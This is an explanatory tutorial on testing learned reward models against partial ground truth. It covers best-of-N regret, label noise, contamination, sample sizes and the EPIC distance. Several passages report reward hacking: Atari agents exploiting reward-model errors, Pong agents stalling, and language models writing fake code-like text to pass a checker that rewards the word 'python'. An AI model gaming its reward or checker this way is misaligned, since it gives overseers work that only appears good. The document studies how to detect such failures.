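# Checking a Learned Reward Model Against Partial Ground Truth Before Relying on It

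## What a learned reward is, and why a small error can cost a lot

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes something an AI system did (a move in a game, a written answer) and returns a number rating how good it was. Developers learn it from data because, for most tasks, nobody can write down the correct scoring rule. They then train another system to score well, or use the scores to choose which of its answers to keep. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) credits this method with a central role in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

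The true reward is the quantity the reward model should capture, whether or not anyone can compute it. The learned reward differs from it somewhere, and the people deciding whether to rely on the learned reward can usually check it against the true reward for only some outputs. The results of these checks are harder to interpret than they look. Optimisation moves a system towards outputs with high scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the reward model scores it too highly.

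### States, actions, policies and regret

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and lands in a new state $s'$. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is a transition, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to it. A whole run of states and actions is a trajectory $\tau$. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

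$$g(\tau; R) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Write $G_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under reward $R$. If someone optimises a learned reward $\hat R$ and gets the policy $\pi_{\hat R}$, when the true reward would have led to $\pi_R$, the regret is

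$$G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat R}),$$

the true reward lost by having used the wrong function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, set the problem up in these terms, and most later work on comparing rewards follows them.

For language models, the decision problem usually reduces to a single step. The prompt $x$ is the state, the complete answer $y$ is the action, and the model receives the reward $r(x, y)$ once, at the end.

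### Learning the reward

The commonest evidence is comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns these choices into scores by assuming that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

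Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and a raw score of 4.2 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with. In practice, developers build the reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number.

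*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and chose between them, taking three to five seconds each time. The researchers summed the predicted rewards over each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, which they modified to allow a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when the right choice is obvious. On the eight robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the real reward.

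A reward can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined preferences with demonstrations on nine games and beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in seven. They also reported cases of reward hacking, where the trained system collects learned reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

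Finally, one can ask for scores directly and fit the model to them by least squares. Christiano's team tested this with an artificial judge that gave the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. People also found it much easier to be consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring a single clip.

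### Optimising against it

With a reward model in hand, the developer can run reinforcement learning. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of answers that scored above average. Unrestrained, this can carry the policy far from anything the reward model saw in its own training, so the usual objective charges for distance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

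Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $\tau$ sets how heavily divergence from it is penalized, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, measured in nats when using natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy produces only outputs from a set that has probability 1/1000 under the starting policy, and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, the divergence is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats.

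Best-of-N is simpler and needs no training at all: draw N answers from the starting policy (the base policy) and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Its divergence has a well-known formula,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The derivation replaces each answer by its rank, a number $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of N such numbers has density $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, where the expectation is $-1/N$. This assumes that no two draws are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close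 for long texts, where any exact wording is very improbable.

The policy's KL divergence from the original policy grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from 16 samples to 4,096 multiplies the work by 256 but raises the divergence only from about 1.8 nats to about 7.3.

### Where the truth is visible

Ground truth is partial when the true reward, or a trusted substitute for it, is known for only some tasks, outputs or comparisons.

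In a simulator, the true reward is available everywhere, and the experimenter chooses to hide it. Christiano and colleagues trained a system from comparisons alone, then used the game's own score to grade the result. This revealed a failure that the learned reward could not have shown. When the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start, a system trained on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless identical rallies.

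Mathematics problems with known answers provide partial ground truth. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key, but unsolved problems have no key, and a matching answer does not show that the reasoning was sound. The program also makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are correct, but that these checkers reject on average some 7 to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation.

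Ground truth is weakest for long research reports. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of AI systems that write such reports, two experts in the relevant field rated each of 45 reports, for a total of 90 ratings. That is a small number for testing a reward model, and human judgments of such reports are also inconsistent. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees, judges agreed with each other on about 68% of comparisons between reports.

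Ground truth can be complete but artificial, exact but limited to solved problems, or scarce and disputed. It also tends to be plentiful for easy tasks, and a reward model's good results on those may not carry over to hard ones.

### One faulty answer in a thousand

Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it ranks one kind of worthless answer above everything else. In this invented example, such answers make up 1 in 1,000 of the base policy's outputs.

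On random pairs of outputs, this model is wrong only when exactly one of the two is faulty, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.2%. It is therefore right on about 99.8% of pairs, an accuracy that few real reward models come near.

Best-of-N selection with this reward picks a faulty answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. To measure the resulting loss in quality, we can assume that the true quality of sound answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that faulty answers have quality 0.

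| N | KL (nats) | Chance of picking a faulty answer | Average true quality of the pick | Same, with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 7.3 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At 16 samples the flaw hardly matters, and the reward model nearly doubles the quality of the output. Quality peaks at about 31 samples and falls below that of a single unselected answer at around 700. At 4,096, the procedure returns a faulty answer almost every time. The reward model is the same in every row, and its accuracy on random pairs stays at 99.8%. The regret, here the gap between the last two columns, rises from about 0.01 to 0.98.

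Average error weighs each mistake by how often the affected outputs appear in the test, while regret weighs it by how often they appear after optimisation. Optimisation can make a rare output hundreds of times more common.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure a reward model by its average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ over the base policy's own answers. Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-N has two parts. One shrinks roughly as $1/N$, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer, and the other grows as $\sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$. For any small error level, they also construct cases in which regret does rise at about that rate, because of improbable answers that turn up only when N is large. If the illustration's reward model gives its faulty answers a score of 1 when the true reward is 0, then $\varepsilon^2$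 is 0.001, and the growing term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 1,000.

### How far the lesson carries

Best-of-N is unusually good at finding rare outputs because it keeps drawing samples. Reinforcement learning need not behave the same way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the family of methods that developers mostly use to train language models by reinforcement learning. It proves that wrong rewards have a negligible effect on the policy when they fall on outputs that are improbable enough at the start. An output contributes to the update in proportion to its probability, so a rare one is barely reinforced. The paper also shows that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up learning, because the policy no longer settles on that answer.

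This does limit the 1-in-1,000 story, but more narrowly than it may seem. The proof concerns a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and the threshold for a small enough probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Experiments also show that modest error rates can do great damage when the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums with decimals and deliberately put faults in the answer checker. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and training stalled at a mediocre level. They then halved the accepted range by keeping only the part on one side of the right answer. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the results were worse, apparently because the models learned to skew their answers in that direction.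 Another checker accepted anything containing the word "python". The models began writing code-like text with made-up results, and Gupta and Joshi report that the share of sums solved ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

In these experiments, a rare error could become common if something else made its trigger more frequent. Trigger word patterns that were rare at the start and appeared mostly in bad answers faded out and did no harm, much as the theory predicts. Patterns that appeared mostly in good answers became more common as good answers did, until the checker was rewarding nearly everything and learning stalled.

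Error doesn't reliably predict regret outside such planted cases either. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions, using other language models as graders. On the hard medical questions, two of the graders agreed about equally well with a panel of stronger judges (both had an F1 score of about 0.76, a measure that combines missed and false approvals). Training with one produced some of the best policies in the study, while training with the other left the policy worse than when it started.

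Conversely, a badly wrong reward can do no harm for a while. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, the system chooses it and the regret is zero. If A is unavailable, the system chooses C, the outcome the user likes least.

### Four kinds of check

No single number measures both error and regret, so people who test reward models use several kinds of check, each of which measures something different.

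Direct comparison measures how far the learned reward function is from the true one, ignoring differences that cannot affect behaviour. The standard example is EPIC, a distance that Gleave's team proposed. Direct comparison needs no trained policy, and it could detect that B and C are swapped even while the system still behaves perfectly. But it needs the true reward, or a good proxy, across a distribution of transitions.

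Held-out scores measure how often the reward model ranks unseen outputs correctly. They are easy to compute and need only comparisons. But the flaw in the illustration barely affects them. On a test of 500 random pairs, the model would make no mistakes more than a third of the time.

In an optimisation test, the developer trains or selects against the reward model while withholding the ground truth, then checks how the true reward changed. The test measures how much optimisation the reward model can withstand before over-optimisation begins, when the learned reward still rises but the true reward falls. In the illustration, selecting the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses to each of a handful of prompts would reveal the flaw, provided someone can judge the selected responses.

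Testers search for overrated outputs to learn whether the reward model scores any answer far too high, and how hard such an answer is to find. A tester who already suspected the faulty kind of answer could write one by hand and score it immediately, whereas random sampling from the base policy would take about a thousand draws to find one.

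## Assembling the ground truth to test against

All of these checks need outputs whose true reward is known. The true reward can come from a program, people, later events or another model. Each source is sometimes wrong, and a tester who doesn't know how often will blame the reward model for the source's errors.

### Rewards that a program can compute

A simulator gives the cleanest ground truth and produces labels with almost no effort, but most tasks people give language models have no simulator. Professional software can check a few more tasks. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work in engineering programs such as Abaqus and FreeCAD, checks their work inside the software. Its developers tested the checking code on 96 reference solutions, 85 alternative solutions that also deserved to pass, and some defective submissions. After they fixed the code, it judged all of them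 correctly. But the defective submissions were easy to spot, because they were either empty or reported results without the design files. Plausible but wrong designs would have been a harder test.

Answer checkers also take almost no compute to run, and their main fault in mathematics is rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that they do this more often on harder datasets and with stronger models. The checkers accepted as few as 78% of the correct answers on one of the harder mathematics datasets, and fewer than 60% on general science. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) ran checkers on pairs of answers certified as equivalent, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Reading a sample of rejected answers is worthwhile before treating the rejections as truth, because Gupta and Joshi cite an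 audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Answer checkers can't grade tasks without a short final answer, such as proofs and essays.

Unit tests run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. They often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software issues, relies on tests that the projects' own developers wrote. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 fixes by leading AI agents that had passed these tests, and wrote stricter ones. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the fixes. In one task the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 fixes that broke on other kinds of password had passed. (Language models helped decide which fixes counted as equivalent to the official one, so the 19.78% depends partly on their judgment.)

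The same tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, a figure that does not apply to the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

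Tests from programming contests do better than a project's own tests, because contest test writers try to catch wrong programs, while a project's developers only wanted to confirm one particular fix. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 contest solutions that had passed the available tests, resubmitted them to the full hidden tests, and found that four (1.85%) failed. Another count for problems from the same source put the figure at 6.5% in a sample of 101. Unit tests don't measure whether code is readable or well designed.

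### What people can judge

Comparing two short game clips takes a few seconds, but comparing written answers takes much longer. The annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, managed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes.

Annotators also disagree a good deal. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and all agreed on 39% of comparisons, against the 6% expected from random guessing. Clearer instructions help. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) rewrote its instructions, the rate at which all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. But the same person can also be inconsistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated the exercise three days later.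 They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Ordinary comparisons leave out tasks on which the annotator can't tell a sound answer from a persuasive one. Those tasks need experts, whose time is the scarcest resource here. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 mathematicians and computer scientists spent more than 1,000 hours grading about 1,300 university-level proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

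Graders can reach firmer verdicts on proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 former olympiad contestants and finalists grade 5,062 proofs. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. Most disagreements came from one judge overlooking an error, which rewriting the instructions could not fix.

### Later events and gold reward models

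Some answers can be checked by waiting, though questions that take decades to settle are no use for this. A forecast of tomorrow's share price is easy to grade the day after, at least in principle. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system that trains AI forecasters on daily questions, could not retrieve the outcome on schedule for 35.65% of them, averaged over five days. It discards those questions, which will skew the set if slow-to-report events differ from the rest. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) stresses how noisy such outcomes are. A forecaster who rightly gives each of many events a 70% chance will look wrong three times in ten, so a fair grade needs many forecasts.

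A gold reward model is a stronger model that stands in for the true reward. Researchers use one when they need labels at every stage of a training run, because it can label any number of outputs and the only expense is running it. Huang and Zeng's team used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their gold model after comparing its labels with human ones on 1,000 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93.

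That is a good result, but it concerns ordinary outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled GPT-4o 14.6% of the time on average, and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. Optimisation may well produce answers like these, so the comparison with human verdicts needs repeating on optimised outputs. Adding more judges gives limited protection. In another study in their synthesis, a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes because the models' errors overlapped so much.

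A gold model may be accurate enough for averages but not for single answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with those of experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends human verification of individual grades. Random errors cancel in an average, but a consistent bias doesn't. For example, Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs when human experts passed 67.7%. Strict voting reduces such leniency but also rejects more sound proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) passed a proof only if three cheap models all accepted it, yet human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. A gold model is least useful on tasks that are too hard for it.

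### What label noise does to a score

Agreement rates can be turned into rough error rates. Suppose two judges each give the wrong one of two labels with probability $p$, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-p)^2 + p^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

Dekoninck and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 5% per judge from 90.4% agreement between judges. The true rate is probably higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error count as agreeing. If we treat the two sessions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* as two judges, the same calculation gives an error rate of 20% from their 68% agreement. This estimate is crude, since some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

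Suppose the judges mislabel a share $p$ of pairs and the reward model is right on a share $q$. If the model's errors are unrelated to the judges', it will match the noisy labels on a share $p + (1 - 2p)q$ of pairs. At $p = 20\%$, a perfect reward model scores 80% and one that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74%. The noise lowers both scores and shrinks the gap between them from ten percentage points to six.

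The usual remedy is to discard contested cases. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed the 15% of samples on which its annotators could not reach a consensus. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluates its reward model only on the 291 clear preferences out of 673. Discarding contested cases leaves cleaner labels but removes the close calls, and best-of-N with a large sample mostly involves close calls among the top few answers. Adding judges costs more but keeps those cases. A majority vote of three independent judges who each err 20% of the time is wrong about 10% of the time.

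### Which outputs to include

A reward model can be accurate on one policy's answers and poor on another's. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch than a weak model's because they look more like good work. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge, working without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A test built from the weak model's answers would have badly overstated the judge's usefulness.

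The most important outputs to test on are on-policy data, meaning outputs from the policy that the reward model will train. Later versions of this policy don't exist yet, so the nearest substitutes are answers from the starting policy, answers that best-of-N selects from it, and answers saved during a short trial training run. Adding answers from a weaker and a stronger model shows how the reward model's accuracy changes with the quality of the writing. The results should stay separate for each source, because a single average would hide a failure on the strongest one.

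If the better answer in a pair usually comes from the stronger model, a reward model can score well by recognising that model's style. Having the same model write both answers, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, prevents this. Public benchmarks use both designs. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues combine human choices between answers from 20 models with 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked. Each of these prompts has 32 sampled answers, enough to simulate best-of-N.

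### Contamination and reuse

If a reward model was trained on the test answers, its score partly measures memorization. The answers may appear in its own training comparisons or in the much larger body of text used to train the language model it was built from, which is hard to inspect. OpenAI tested whether three models from different companies had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce official fixes or exact wording from task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID.

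Rewording a public question doesn't make its solution private. Gonzalez's team rephrased every problem in their benchmark and then had an AI agent search the web for solutions. It reached a confident verdict on 214 problems and found solutions to 88. New questions are safer. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took most of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots and checked them for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Related items, such as all comparisons by one person or all variants of one problem, also need to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data.

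Even clean data gives inflated scores if the developer also uses it to choose a reward model. Suppose that 20 reward models are all right on exactly 70% of pairs in the long run, and a developer tests them on 500 pairs. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, and the developer will pick it and report 74%. Testing the winner once on pairs that played no part in the choice would bring the expected score back to 70%. One part of the ground truth must therefore stay untouched until the end. It works only once, because if the developer looks at the result, changes the reward model and tests again, that part has become selection data too.

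The same thing can happen to a whole field. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first RewardBench tracked scores on their new version less closely for other developers' reward models than for models Malik's team had trained. They took this as a possible sign that developers had been tuning to the old test.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a reward model ranks all 500 random pairs in a test correctly, and that the labels are perfect. If its true error rate is $e$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-e)^{500}$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

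$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%.$$

That sounds reassuring. But suppose the errors all come from one overrated kind of answer, like the planted flaw in the earlier 1-in-1,000 example, and let $f$ be its share of outputs. The error rate on pairs is then $2f(1-f)$, so $f$ can be as high as 0.3%. Best-of-1,000 would then pick such an answer with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 95\%.$$

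The two 95% figures match because 500 pairs contain 1,000 answers, so best-of-1,000 draws as many answers as the whole test did and is just as likely to encounter the flaw. To bring the chance of a bad pick below 5%, $f$ would have to be below about 0.005%, and establishing that takes about 29,000 pairs with no errors. At an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, one expert would need roughly 15 years.

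Real tests are weaker than this. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will appear to make about 25 mistakes in 500, and a flaw that adds three more will go unnoticed unless someone re-examines every disagreement. The bound also assumes independent items. In *VeRA* (2026), which uses programs to generate variants of competition problems, experts audited 209 variants and found no errors. Treating the variants as independent gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But variants from the same program can share a mistake, and counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the bound to 2.0%.

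### How many reward models are enough

Sample size also matters when researchers test whether reward models that score well on a check produce better policies. Here the sample size is the number of reward models, which stays small because each one needs its own policy training run. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models using best-of-N, which needs no policy training, but only 17 using reinforcement learning.

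The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For eight reward models it equals $1 - \sum d^2 / 84$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Unrelated rankings of eight items often look similar by chance, so the correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With 17 models the threshold is just under 0.5.

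A correlation that passes the threshold can still be a very imprecise estimate. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.74 over eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.95. Over 113 models, the range would be about 0.64 to 0.82 if the models were independent, but often they aren't. Many of Malik's reward models share a base model or training data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

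## Measuring the distance to a known reward function with EPIC

In a simulator, a tester can compute the true reward of any transition and average the gap between it and the learned reward. This average can be large when two reward functions agree on the best policy and small when they disagree. Suppose an environment has two states, 1 and 2, and the true reward $R_A$ is 1 for every step ending in state 2 and 0 otherwise. Doubling $R_A$ creates an average gap of 0.5 per transition but does not change which policy is best. A reward that gives 1 for ending in state 1 instead favours the opposite behaviour, and its average gap from $R_A$ is 1. Multiplying these two opposed rewards by 0.001 shrinks the gap between them to 0.001, but their best policies are still opposite.

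A useful distance has to ignore the differences that can't affect behaviour and keep the rest, as EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) does.

### Scaling and potential shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant $\lambda$ multiplies every return by $\lambda$, so the best policy stays the best. Potential shaping is less obvious. Give each state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to every transition the reward

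$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential now earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the first term shrinks to zero as the trajectory gets longer. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. In their slides on EPIC, Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as moving reward in time.

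*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can still collect positive shaping reward on every step of a loop. If every state has a potential of −10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaping reward is $-9 + 10 = 1$ per step. But the discounted total is 10 whatever the policy does, so looping has no advantage. Adding a constant to the reward is therefore a special case of shaping.

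Other additions are risky. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a bicycle-riding robot that earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles near it. Potential shaping would have subtracted reward during the half of each circle that led away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that any addition other than potential shaping can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

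Two rewards therefore count as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive $\lambda$ and then shaping it with some potential gives the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any starting state and any transition dynamics. They can still differ in how quickly a policy trains on them, which is why people use shaping.

### The EPIC procedure

EPIC starts with canonicalisation, which rewrites each reward so that all shaped versions of it become identical. The tester picks a distribution $\mathcal{D}_S$ over states and a distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$ over actions, draws $S$ and $S'$ independently from the first and $A$ from the second, and computes

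$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The formula removes shaping because the potentials cancel. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. It also lowers $\gamma R(s',A,S')$, the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, by $\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the first term. Subtracting $R(s,A,S')$, the average reward for leaving the old state, cancels the $-\Phi(s)$. Both averages also pick up multiples of the mean potential, which the last term removes along with any constant added to the reward. Canonical rewards average zero over the transitions leaving any state, if $A$ and $S'$ come from the chosen distributions.

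The tester then draws transitions from a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so this takes care of $\lambda$. The EPIC distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for perfectly opposed ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Because the formula takes a square root, even a distance of 0.1 requires a correlation of 0.98.

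In the two-state environment, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let all distributions be uniform. The calculation needs only one action because the reward does not depend on the action. Let $R_B$ be $R_A$ shaped with potentials of 0 for state 1 and 10 for state 2.

| Transition | $R_A$ | Shaping | $R_B$ | $C(R_A)$ | $C(R_B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1→2 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
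| 2→1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2→2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw columns differ by 5 on average. Their correlation is 0.71, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.38, about half the distance between uncorrelated rewards. In $R_B$, the average reward is 5 for leaving state 1, −5 for leaving state 2, and 0 overall, so the canonical reward for the transition 1→2 is $10 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 5 - 0 = 0.5$. The canonical columns match exactly, so the EPIC distance is 0.

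Canonicalising $R_A$ only subtracted its mean of 0.5. The same happens with any reward that depends only on the state the system enters, so for such rewards EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), which tests how well AI systems predict an agent's progress towards a goal, uses this shortcut and averages the distance over trajectories. If the correlation is computed separately for each trajectory, the average can't show whether a reward model scores a failed trajectory above a successful one, because correlation ignores each trajectory's overall reward level.

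In larger environments the tester estimates the averages by sampling. Using 32,768 sampled transitions and as many state–action pairs for the averages requires about a billion evaluations of each reward function. That is feasible for the small networks in these experiments but not for a reward model built from a large language model. Many of the evaluations are of transitions that can't happen, because the formula draws the next state independently of the current one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that these evaluations query learned rewards outside their training data.

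For single-step tasks such as answering a prompt, we can set $\gamma = 0$. Shaping then adds the same arbitrary amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt, and canonicalisation subtracts the average reward for that prompt. This suits models trained on comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only reward differences between answers to the same prompt and so leaves these amounts undetermined. But the average for each prompt would have to use only answers to that prompt, whereas the EPIC formula, taken literally, would also include answers to other prompts.

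### From distance to regret

For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues proved that optimising $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$ costs at most

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

Here $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the optimal policies for the two rewards, and $\|R_A\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. $K$ is large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than $K$ times as likely under either policy as under the coverage distribution. If a transition can occur under either policy but not under the coverage distribution, no such $K$ exists and the bound does not apply.

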